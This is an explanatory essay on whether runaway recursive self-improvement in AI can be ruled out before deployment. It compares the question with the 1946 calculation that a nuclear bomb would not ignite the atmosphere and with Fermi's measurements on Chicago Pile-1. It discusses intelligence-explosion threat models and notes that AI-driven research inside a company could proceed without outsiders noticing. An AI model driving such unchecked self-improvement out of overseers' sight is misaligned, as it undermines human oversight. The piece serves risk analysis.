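# Bounding self-amplifying AI capability gains before deployment

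## What it means to bound a self-amplifying process in advance

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research and development (R&D), the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were by then writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A better model can help its developer build a better successor, which can help build the one after that. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, whereas Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also counts cases in which humans still do almost all of the work.

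The loop raises the question of whether anyone can show, before a new AI system is deployed, that it will not set off a runaway series of further gains. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the runaway case as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that governments have to prepare beforehand because progress would then outpace normal policymaking. Physicists have faced similar questions. A 1946 report, for example, examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

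### Good's argument and its hidden premise

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument that the series must run away. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. As Ord notes, the argument implicitly relies on this step repeating, with each new machine designing a better one.

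Repeated self-improvement does not necessarily produce an explosion, because each step might be smaller than the last. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument for an explosion into steps to find the assumption it depends on. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves by some margin. For the process to continue, that machine must be able to build one that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

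If the thesis fails, the gains can shrink with each generation. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded without end, these increases total about 21%, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine is more intelligent than its creator.

Chalmers nevertheless finds the thesis plausible. He points out that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is modest on a wide scale of possible minds, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence for such a strong claim. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and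 2022, while the evidence suggests that machine intelligence grew by much less. Neither example settles the matter. The Turing case concerns a single step, but the thesis has to hold over many. The transistor case shows weak returns to hardware alone and leaves open what a more capable designer could do with the other inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue, as most economists would, that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if an input that AI cannot supply slows the loop.

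### Gain per cycle

Whether self-improvement keeps growing or dies out depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces on average. Nuclear physicists call the equivalent number for a chain reaction k. Turing (1950) applied the idea to minds. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but admitted that he had no convincing argument either way. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) used k to sort opinions about self-improving AI into a "fizzle" (k below 1), a "combustion" (k slightly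 above 1) and an "explosion" (k well above 1). He added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

The gain per cycle, k, is the amount of new reaction or improvement that one unit produces in the next round of the feedback. Take an initial improvement of one unit and a k of 0.9. The next round adds 0.9 units, the round after that 0.81, then 0.729, and the total is

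S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Everything after the first unit is a copy of the whole series multiplied by k, so the total S satisfies S = 1 + kS, which gives S = 1/(1 − k). The total is 10 units when k = 0.9 and 100 units when k = 0.99. At k = 1, the critical threshold, each round is as large as the last and the total never stops growing. At k = 1.01, each round is larger than the last, and the formula no longer applies.

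| Gain per cycle (k) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | no limit |

*Totals count the initial unit as the first round.*

A subcritical process can still produce a large gain. At k = 0.99, the feedback dies out only after multiplying the original improvement by 100. Showing that k is below 1 is therefore much less useful than showing how far below 1 it is.

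Near the threshold, a small error in k can change the projected total from finite to unlimited. Suppose an analyst estimates k at 0.97, with a possible error of 0.04 in either direction. The central value implies a total of about 33 units and the low end about 14, while at the high end the total grows without limit. Watching the first few rounds would not help much, because after ten rounds the totals for k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 differ by less than 10 percent. Telling them apart would take unusually clean data on AI progress.

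The value of k also leaves out time. At k = 1.01, the output of a round doubles after about 70 rounds, which takes about 17 years if a round lasts three months and ten weeks if it lasts a day. The length of a round is called the generation time, and for AI it varies enormously with the kind of improvement. Chan and colleagues observe that new hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction, while a developer can use a software improvement in its research almost immediately. Training a new model falls in between and can currently take three months or more. Yudkowsky gives an example from reactor physics, where a reaction with a k of 1.0006 can double every two minutes, which is slow enough for operators to manage by hand, or every tenth of a second, depending on how promptly the neutrons appear.

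### Carrying the threshold over to AI

The value of k depends on the unit of measurement, and intelligence has no agreed unit, whereas neutrons can be counted. If a model's score rises from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, the gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each gain is twice the one before, so k is 2. Rescaling the score so that every doubling counts as one point makes the same gains equal, and k becomes 1. Chalmers noted that for any measure on which Good's argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. A claim that an AI process is subcritical therefore means little without a stated measure of the gains.

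The value of k can also change from one round to the next. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power and data among the inputs that could run short and weaken the loop. A process could start above the threshold and later drop below it, or start below it and rise above it if AI takes over more of the work.

Economists who model the loop tend to define the threshold differently, which can cause confusion. Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, instead of the gain per round. Their elasticity links the level of AI technology to the speed at which it improves. If a 1% higher level makes improvement more than 1% faster, growth accelerates by itself. If the figure is exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it is less, the growth rate falls over time. The critical value is again 1, but below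 it the level still rises without limit. In one of Ord's cases, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of the level, an elasticity of one half. The level then rises with the square of time, so growth slows in percentage terms but never stops. A finding of "below 1" in an economic model is therefore weaker than the same finding about a reactor. This matters for the literature on returns to research, which covers how much progress a given increase in research effort produces.

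### Bounds, estimates, forecasts and measurements

A claim about k can be a bound, an estimate, a forecast or a measurement. The figures in the following examples are invented. "k cannot exceed 0.95 as long as the supply of computing power stays fixed" is a bound, a limit that holds for every case within stated assumptions. "k is about 0.9" is an estimate, a best value based on incomplete evidence, and the true value may be higher or lower. "k will pass 1 in 2028" is a forecast, a statement about what will happen at a later date. "k was 0.8 between the last two models" is a measurement of something that has already occurred.

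Anthropic's report contains real examples of the last three. The 80% share of merged code is a measurement. The estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams, in which the median respondent put their output at around four times what it would have been without any AI model. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. It also forecasts that, if the present trend continues, AI systems could in 2027 take on tasks that would take a person weeks.

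A true bound requires mathematics. Ord shows that if every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, capability can never grow faster than it would if every trip took exactly that minimum. This holds however clever the systems become, provided they cannot complete a trip in less than the minimum time.

Only a bound can rule out the runaway case. An estimate of 0.9 is reassuring if the error is small, but close to useless if the true value could be above 1. A measurement describes existing models, while the worry is about a model that has not yet been built or put to use. But a bound depends entirely on its assumptions. If the analyst has missed a way the process can feed itself, the bound may be wrong by any amount, and the calculation will not reveal the error. A bound can also be correct but too loose to be useful. Ord's limit rules out infinite growth in a finite time but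 still allows growth much faster than exponential.

### When the analysis could come

A developer could do such an analysis before training a model, before using it internally, or before releasing it to the public. The available evidence differs a good deal between these stages.

Before training, there is no model to test, so the analyst has only theory and evidence from earlier models. This is the only stage at which a worrying estimate could keep the system from being built, but it is also when an estimate is hardest to make. Once training ends, the developer can test the model on research tasks, though it cannot yet know how much the model will speed up a whole organisation. By public release, the developer may have used the model internally for weeks or months, which would give it the best evidence of the three stages.

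By then, however, the feedback may already be running. The research that produces the next model takes place inside the company, so the developer's use of a model in its own work, called internal use, is enough to start the loop. Chan and colleagues stress that the relevant systems are used inside the company first and that much of the research could pass to them without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic's chart of the code its staff produce marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, separately from the model's release. A review timed to a model's release can protect the public from dangers that come with public access, but a review meant to guard against a self-amplifying gain has to come before internal use begins.

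### Three yardsticks of AI progress

Whatever the timing, the analyst needs some quantity in which to express a gain. Three recur in the research on this subject.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produces the standard figures. The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

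Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power (compute) needed to train a model to a given level of capability. A new training method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency.

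## The calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

All three yardsticks capture the feedback in AI research only indirectly. Physicists who asked whether a nuclear explosion could spread through the air could use a better quantity, energy. A nuclear reaction in the air keeps going only if each region it heats releases more energy than it loses. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, could therefore reduce a question about the whole atmosphere to one comparison.

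### The worry of 1942

In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb physics. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was interested in fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei. He hoped that a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could supply enough heat to ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

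Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, who later published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into carbon and oxygen, and release a lot of energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a train journey to Chicago and a talk at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought more experiments were necessary.

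Bethe worked out how often two nitrogen nuclei could fuse. Both carry a positive charge, so they have to collide very hard to overcome their repulsion. He found fusion "incredibly unlikely", and by his account Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller then assigned Konopinski to do the calculation properly.

German physicists faced a similar question. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who asked Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction was certain to stay under control and got no final answer.

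Bethe told Horgan that by 16 July 1945, when the Trinity test set off the first atomic bomb, he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite. He said his only worry was that the bomb would be a dud, since he had helped design the device that started the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw a much longer flash than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

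Documents from the time show a little less confidence than Bethe remembered. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. On 31 October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison, but he was still admitting that the wartime answer depended on physics nobody had checked directly.

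### When the report was written

The calculation that survives in full is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. The document-room stamp on its last page is from 1946, and the exact date appears in the references of *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter by the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Popular accounts often wrongly place the report before Trinity. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, has Teller and Konopinski announcing their findings six months before the test.

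There are also surviving references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, apparently unpublished, and Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers". So the physicists did the analysis in advance, but the available version is a later write-up, and nobody can say how closely it follows the wartime reasoning.

The report also stayed secret for decades. Wiescher and Langanke date its declassification to 1979, but Batzel gave the date as 2 February 1973 in a 1975 letter, so 1979 cannot be right.

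### How fast nitrogen could burn

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller began with nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, carbon or the rare gases, so they can release the most energy when they fuse. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways. The three physicists took as their standard case the reaction that produces magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). One other reaction releases more, but it is rare and gives off much of its energy as gamma rays, which would escape without heating the air. The physicists therefore assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, although many would release less.

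They then needed the reaction rate, which physicists express through a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They had no measurement of it, so they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, which gives about 2 barns. They did the calculation twice. The more pessimistic version used 2 barns at every energy, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. The other used 2 barns only for collisions energetic enough to overcome the repulsion, and George Gamow's formula for the small chance that slower nuclei fuse anyway.

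Both versions followed a policy that they stated openly, of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

They also looked for other reactions that might help the burning spread. A bomb over the sea could add hydrogen to the air as steam, but hydrogen has a smaller cross section, at most about 1 barn. The fragments of one fusion could also strike fresh nitrogen and cause further reactions. They did have measurements of these reactions for neutrons and alpha particles, and the cross sections peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They judged all these contributions too small to matter beside the 2 barns they had already allowed.

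The energy gain follows from these numbers. The report gives temperatures in MeV as well, with 1 MeV equal to about 11.6 billion degrees. At 10 MeV, nitrogen nuclei pass one another at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second. Air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. The number of fusions that one nucleus would undergo per second, if it could keep going, is density times cross section times speed:

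(4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 150,000

Each fusion uses up two nuclei, so each nucleus accounts for half of the 17.7 MeV. The gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second, or 1.3 MeV per microsecond. The report's own formula for the harsher version, with T as the temperature in MeV, is

gain = 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond per nucleus

At T = 10 this also comes to 1.3.

### The loss to radiation and the safety factor

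Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Fusion fragments transfer energy to the surrounding nuclei, which transfer some of it to the electrons. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron emits X-rays (bremsstrahlung). Air at these temperatures is transparent to the X-rays, so they escape, and their energy can no longer drive fusion.

The electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei because they radiate energy so quickly. The calculation set their temperature at the value where they receive energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiate it away, which gave the energy loss for any nuclear temperature. Dividing this loss by the energy gained from fusion gave a ratio called the safety factor. When the safety factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

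In the version of the calculation that allows for repulsion between nuclei, the safety factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, because few nuclei collide hard enough to fuse while the electrons go on radiating energy. It drops quickly as the temperature rises and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

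A safety factor of 1.6 means that a nucleus gaining 1.3 MeV per microsecond loses about 2.1 MeV in the same time, so the ratio of gain to loss is about 0.63. This ratio is a gain per cycle, because the air produces 0.63 units of new fusion energy for every unit it radiates away. If the ratio stayed at 0.63, the air would give off a total of 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 times the energy that the bomb had put into it. The actual total would be smaller, because the safety factor rises again as the air cools.

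The margin was thin by engineering standards. If the true cross section at these temperatures had been 3.2 barns instead of the assumed 2, energy gain would have matched energy loss. The area within which two nuclei touch is a natural upper guess for the cross section, but quantum effects can make it far larger, as happens with slow neutrons. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" itself calls for better measurements.

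Wiescher and Langanke note that the early Trinity fireball was opaque, so X-rays could not escape and carry away its heat. But according to the report, trapped radiation has to fill the hot region with energy, and at high temperatures this takes far more energy than fusion can supply. Batzel later calculated that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned and the radiation stayed inside, the temperature would settle below 0.0015 MeV, with over 99% of the energy in the radiation. The dangerous region, around 10 MeV, is more than 6,000 times hotter.

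### The size of bomb required

A safety factor of 1.6 would be worrying only if a bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air around real nuclear explosions reaches a few million degrees.

The volume of hot air matters as well. An alpha particle from nitrogen fusion travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy, so most would escape from a much smaller hot region and its centre would cool. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" therefore calculates the energy needed to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV. A bomb that put all its energy into heating the air would have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms of material, compared with about one kilogram at Trinity. The paper estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air this way, which raises the requirement to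 about 150 million kilograms. This is why it states that only bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat that much air to 10 MeV.

They did not think this covered every case. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because deuterium radiates less and would leave more energy for the air. They also considered the possibility that nitrogen fused only into carbon and oxygen, as Teller had first suggested. Those heavier fragments stop sooner, so a sphere of 7 metres would be large enough. Heating it would take about 500 times less energy than heating the 57-metre sphere, because its volume is smaller by that factor. But this reaction also releases less energy, which raises the safety factor. The limited size of the bomb was therefore a second reason to expect safety, but a weaker one in the long run, since nothing in physics stops people from building larger bombs.

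The safety factor of 1.6 leaves out another source of energy loss, which grows with the volume of hot air. In a large volume, an X-ray is likely to hit an electron on its way out. The electrons are so hot that the X-ray usually gains energy in the collision, a form of Compton scattering, and carries that energy away. The authors calculated that this loss would quench the reaction within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

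### The authors' reservation

The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that an unlimited spread is even less likely. But it allows that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. The calculations treat the fire as a hot sphere, and later as a flat front moving through the air, so they don't cover a reaction that spreads in some other shape. The report calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and has no satisfactory experimental foundation.

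"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also gives a warning that retellings usually omit. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air, so a proof that the reaction would die out would not have shown that it was harmless.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a later review, mentions the reservation but still finds the analysis convincing because it rests on well-established physical principles. That seems a fair judgement of the nitrogen calculation, though it doesn't take the question of other modes of burning any further than the original analysis did.

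The physicist Percy Bridgman had made the more general objection a few months earlier, in March 1946. The United States was preparing to test nuclear bombs at Bikini Atoll, one of them under water, and he feared that a bomb might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that nobody can imagine everything that might happen so far outside what is known, and that this made even a slight risk of such a disaster hard to justify. A safety factor cannot fully answer that objection.

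In the same month, Bethe tried to reassure the public in *Can Air or Water Be Exploded?*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020. He compared the sea with the stars. At 20 million degrees, the basic reaction between hydrogen nuclei would take several billion years to use up a star's hydrogen, and an explosion would need the reaction to go at least 10¹⁷ times faster. According to Time magazine, Bethe also told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", a weaker claim than he made later.

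### "Three in one million"

The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, not from the report. In the article, the novelist Pearl Buck recounted a conversation with Compton. As Inside Science quotes it, Compton said that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved to be more than "approximately three in one million". Calculation then "proved the figures slightly less", and the project continued.

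In Buck's version, three in a million is the highest risk Compton was willing to accept, and the calculated risk is an unstated number just below it. Retellings tend to merge the two, and at least one changes the figure. In a note added to his Bethe interview, Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than "one in three million". One in three million is a ninth of three in a million.

Bethe rejected the number. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities", he wrote in 1976; "it is simply impossible." He said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, let alone Konopinski's much better ones.

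Bethe and Compton were both speaking long after the events, so neither memory should carry too much weight. The form of the calculation is better evidence. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared two rates of energy flow, which produces a ratio. To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into odds, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the assumed cross section was too low, or that the three had overlooked a process. The report contains no such estimate, and no document has come to light in which anyone made one during the war. Compton may well have had a threshold in mind, but it is much harder to believe that a calculation came out just under it.

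The wartime argument gave physicists in 1945 a strong reason to think the atmosphere was safe, but there was some unmeasured uncertainty about the argument itself. Neither Bethe's "impossible" nor the other man's phrase expresses this very well.

### Later measurements and calculations

Physicists did the further work that the report had asked for. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured fusion probability was smaller than the one assumed in 1946. Measurements from the 1970s suggest that the cross section never exceeds about 1 barn. Halving the assumed 2 barns doubles the lowest safety factor from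 1.6 to about 3.2.

By then the question had come up again in public. In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin*. He cited Buck's figure and warned that a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea. Bethe replied with his flat denial that this could happen. Dudley conceded some points and raised new possibilities, and the editor then ended the exchange.

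Dudley's article also led the government to ask Livermore for a new assessment. Batzel's answer, dated 23 December 1975, described computer calculations with more pessimistic assumptions than those of 1946. For the air, his staff assumed a nitrogen cross section five times that of touching nuclei, and kept it at 1 barn even for slow collisions, in which repulsion makes fusion almost impossible. They simulated a 375-megaton source that released its energy in a fraction of a microsecond. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the source's energy.

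A fivefold reaction rate would lower the smallest safety factor in the 1946 report from 1.6 to about 0.3, well inside the dangerous range. The simulated fire still went out at that rate, because the air near the source lost heat to radiation too quickly. The conclusion that the atmosphere would not ignite therefore did not depend on the thin margin at 10 MeV.

In its calculation for the sea, Livermore assumed a 500-megaton source in water with over 100 times the natural concentration of deuterium. Fusion added 0.006% to the source's energy. The reaction did not spread even in pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces the ordinary hydrogen.

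Batzel's staff also examined a possibility closer to the "less simple mode" that the 1946 paper had left open. The physicist J. R. McNally had proposed chains in which fast particles from one reaction directly cause the next, before they slow down and share their energy with the surrounding air. The 1946 method averaged over particles in thermal balance, so it could have missed such a chain. Livermore followed the particles without assuming thermal balance and found no growing chain, because the particles slowed too quickly and side reactions absorbed them.

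Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the most general treatment in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They asked what conditions would allow a nuclear detonation to travel any distance through an atmosphere or an ocean. The earth's air and seas do not meet those conditions. An ocean with twenty times the real concentration of deuterium could burn, but only if something released about 20 million megatons to start it, compared with the roughly 50 megatons released by the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961.

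Most of these checks came from the weapons laboratories, and Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so they were not fully independent of one another. The measured cross sections are firmer evidence, since physicists elsewhere can repeat the measurements. As another check, Batzel observed that stars have held the right ingredients at high temperatures for billions of years, and that nobody has seen nitrogen in them burn anomalously fast.

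### Why a bound was possible

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller produced something close to a bound without ever having measured the reaction they were worried about, because the laws governing the energy were already known. The masses of the nuclei fix how much energy a fusion reaction can release, regardless of the bomb. By 1946, physicists also understood the electrical repulsion between nuclei and the radiation from fast electrons well. The official history of the Manhattan Project based its reassurance on the electrical repulsion, which it counted among the best-understood phenomena in physics.

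The main unknown was the fusion cross section, but the calculation needed only a value that was almost certainly too high, which could be estimated from the size of the nucleus. If the air failed to ignite at that value, it would also fail to ignite at any lower one. A similar calculation for AI would need a comparable worst case for how much one improvement can contribute to the next. Finding one is the main difficulty for proposals to copy the calculation.

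Finally, the calculation reduced the question to a single ratio that could be computed at each temperature and compared with 1. A critic could challenge the result by finding a larger gain or a smaller loss. Dudley and McNally proposed specific reactions that would increase the gain, and Livermore could test them.

The list of reactions could still be incomplete. Wiescher and Langanke point to one that the 1946 analysis did not consider, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Bomb tests had roughly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. That reaction could not have ignited the atmosphere, but missing a reaction can have far more serious consequences, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb found in 1954.

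## Chicago Pile-1 and the measured approach to a chain reaction

The physicists who studied the atmosphere hoped to show that k stayed below 1. Another Manhattan Project group, in Chicago, was trying to push k just above 1 and wanted to predict when that would happen. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues stacked uranium and graphite into a large, flattened sphere, called a pile, under the stands of a university sports field. Chicago Pile-1 sustained the first controlled nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

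With the materials the Chicago Pile-1 team had, k would be only a few per cent above 1 even in an infinitely large pile, so they had to measure it to within a fraction of a per cent. A deliberately pessimistic estimate like the one for the atmosphere would not have been precise enough.

### Test piles too small to react

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, it releases two or three more on average. Graphite slows these neutrons down, which makes them likelier to split another nucleus. Many never do, because the graphite or impurities absorb them, uranium absorbs them without splitting, or they escape through the surface. A smaller fraction of neutrons escapes from a larger pile, because volume grows faster than surface area. The same mixture of uranium and graphite therefore has a lower k in any real pile than it would in an infinite one.

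Fermi's group could measure the endless-pile value on a small structure. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the group built thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the results for three that tested the materials of the final pile. Each was a block about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres high, with neutron sources near the bottom. The group measured neutron intensity at several heights with indium foils, which become radioactive when neutrons hit them.

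The intensity fell by a constant factor per centimetre of height. If each neutron in an endless pile produced exactly one successor, escape through the sides alone would make the intensity fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 58 centimetres. In the first of the three blocks, the same fall took 62.7 centimetres, so the neutrons were more than replacing themselves. The formula is

k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

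where a is the effective width of the block (256.9 cm) and b is the distance over which the intensity falls by a factor of e. L² measures how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it, and was 712 cm² in this block. The result is k = 1.032. Purer graphite raised k to 1.039, and uranium metal in place of uranium oxide raised it to about 1.07.

These results also predict the critical size. Neutron escape from a sphere of radius R lowers k by about L²π²/R², and the sphere becomes critical when this loss equals k for an endless pile minus 1. Averaged over the materials in the pile, Fermi's test results imply a critical radius of about 367 centimetres, but the real pile became critical at about 355. Fermi concluded that the k measured in the test piles was too low by 0.003 or 0.004. The error was small but in the dangerous direction, because a pile of the predicted size would already have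 been past the threshold.

### Reading the threshold from the unfinished pile

The group therefore kept measuring as they built the pile. Uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, so the pile always contained some neutrons. Below the threshold, each of these starts a chain that dies out, and the total number of neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k), the sum derived earlier for any subcritical process. As k approaches 1, that level rises without limit.

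The neutron count at the centre of a growing pile rises so steeply that it is hard to extrapolate, so Fermi plotted a quantity close to its inverse, R²/A, where A is the count and R is the pile's effective radius. Smyth explains the choice in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project. If k for an infinitely large pile were exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay constant. If k is above 1, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

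| Layers completed | Neutron count per minute (A) | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 50 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 54 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |
| 57 | no steady value | – | – |

*Counts and ratios come from Fermi's report. Each prediction extends a straight line through that row and the one above it until R²/A reaches zero.*

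Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and the group stopped at layer 57. The earlier readings would have put it several layers too low, which was an error on the safe side. Herbert Anderson, who led the night shift, says in a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum that the group expected the pile to become critical at layer 51. That figure fits the readings from the middle of construction better than the last ones.

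The raw count would have been a poor guide. It rose by a factor of 2.3 between layers 47 and 51 and by 2.8 between layers 51 and 54. Those increases do not show that, with three more layers, the count would no longer settle at a steady value.

Well before the critical layer, the builders put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. They took the strips out once a day to measure how close the pile was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Any one strip was enough to hold the finished pile below that threshold. When the builders added the last layer on 1 December, Anderson and his colleague Walter Zinn were sure that the pile would run, but they locked the strips in place and waited for Fermi.

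### 2 December 1942

The next morning George Weil stood beside the pile to move the last control rod. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding a weighted emergency rod, and three others waited above with a cadmium solution to pour over the pile. At 10:37 Weil pulled his rod part of the way out. Fermi pointed to the level on the chart where the recording pen would settle, and it settled there. Over the next hour Weil withdrew the rod in further steps, and Fermi predicted every level correctly, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Then an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because its trigger point was too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

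At 3:25 in the afternoon (now officially 3:36), Fermi asked for the cadmium rod to be pulled out another foot. He told Arthur Compton that this time the trace would climb and "not level off". It rose exponentially until the pile was producing about half a watt. Fermi reports that the automatic safety device then ended the run, but in the Department's account he ordered the shutdown himself. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

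### Delayed neutrons

How fast the reaction grows at a k of 1.0006 depends on the generation time. Fermi's data on the graphite imply that a neutron travelled about 3 metres before something absorbed it. At 2.2 kilometres per second, that takes about 1.5 milliseconds. The time for the reaction to grow by a factor of e is the generation time divided by k − 1:

0.0015 s / 0.0006 = 2.5 s

At that rate the reaction would have doubled every 1.7 seconds, much too fast for a man moving a rod by hand.

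The reaction grew far more slowly because a few neutrons arrive late, released by fragments of split nuclei seconds after the split. Smyth quotes a report from May 1942, more than six months before the pile ran, in which the physicists Snell, Nedzel and Ibser measured the effect. They bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons from a particle accelerator, switched off the beam and counted the neutrons still coming out. These fell into four groups with half-lives from 2.5 to 57 seconds, and made up 1.0% of all fission neutrons, give or take 0.2%. The modern figure for uranium-235, the isotope that undergoes most of the fission, is about 0.65%. Clifford (1972) measured 0.0174 delayed neutrons per fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, about 0.7% of the total.

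Averaged over the four groups, the delay is about 18 seconds. If 0.65% of neutrons arrive that late, the average generation time becomes

0.0015 s + 0.0065 × 18 s ≈ 0.12 s

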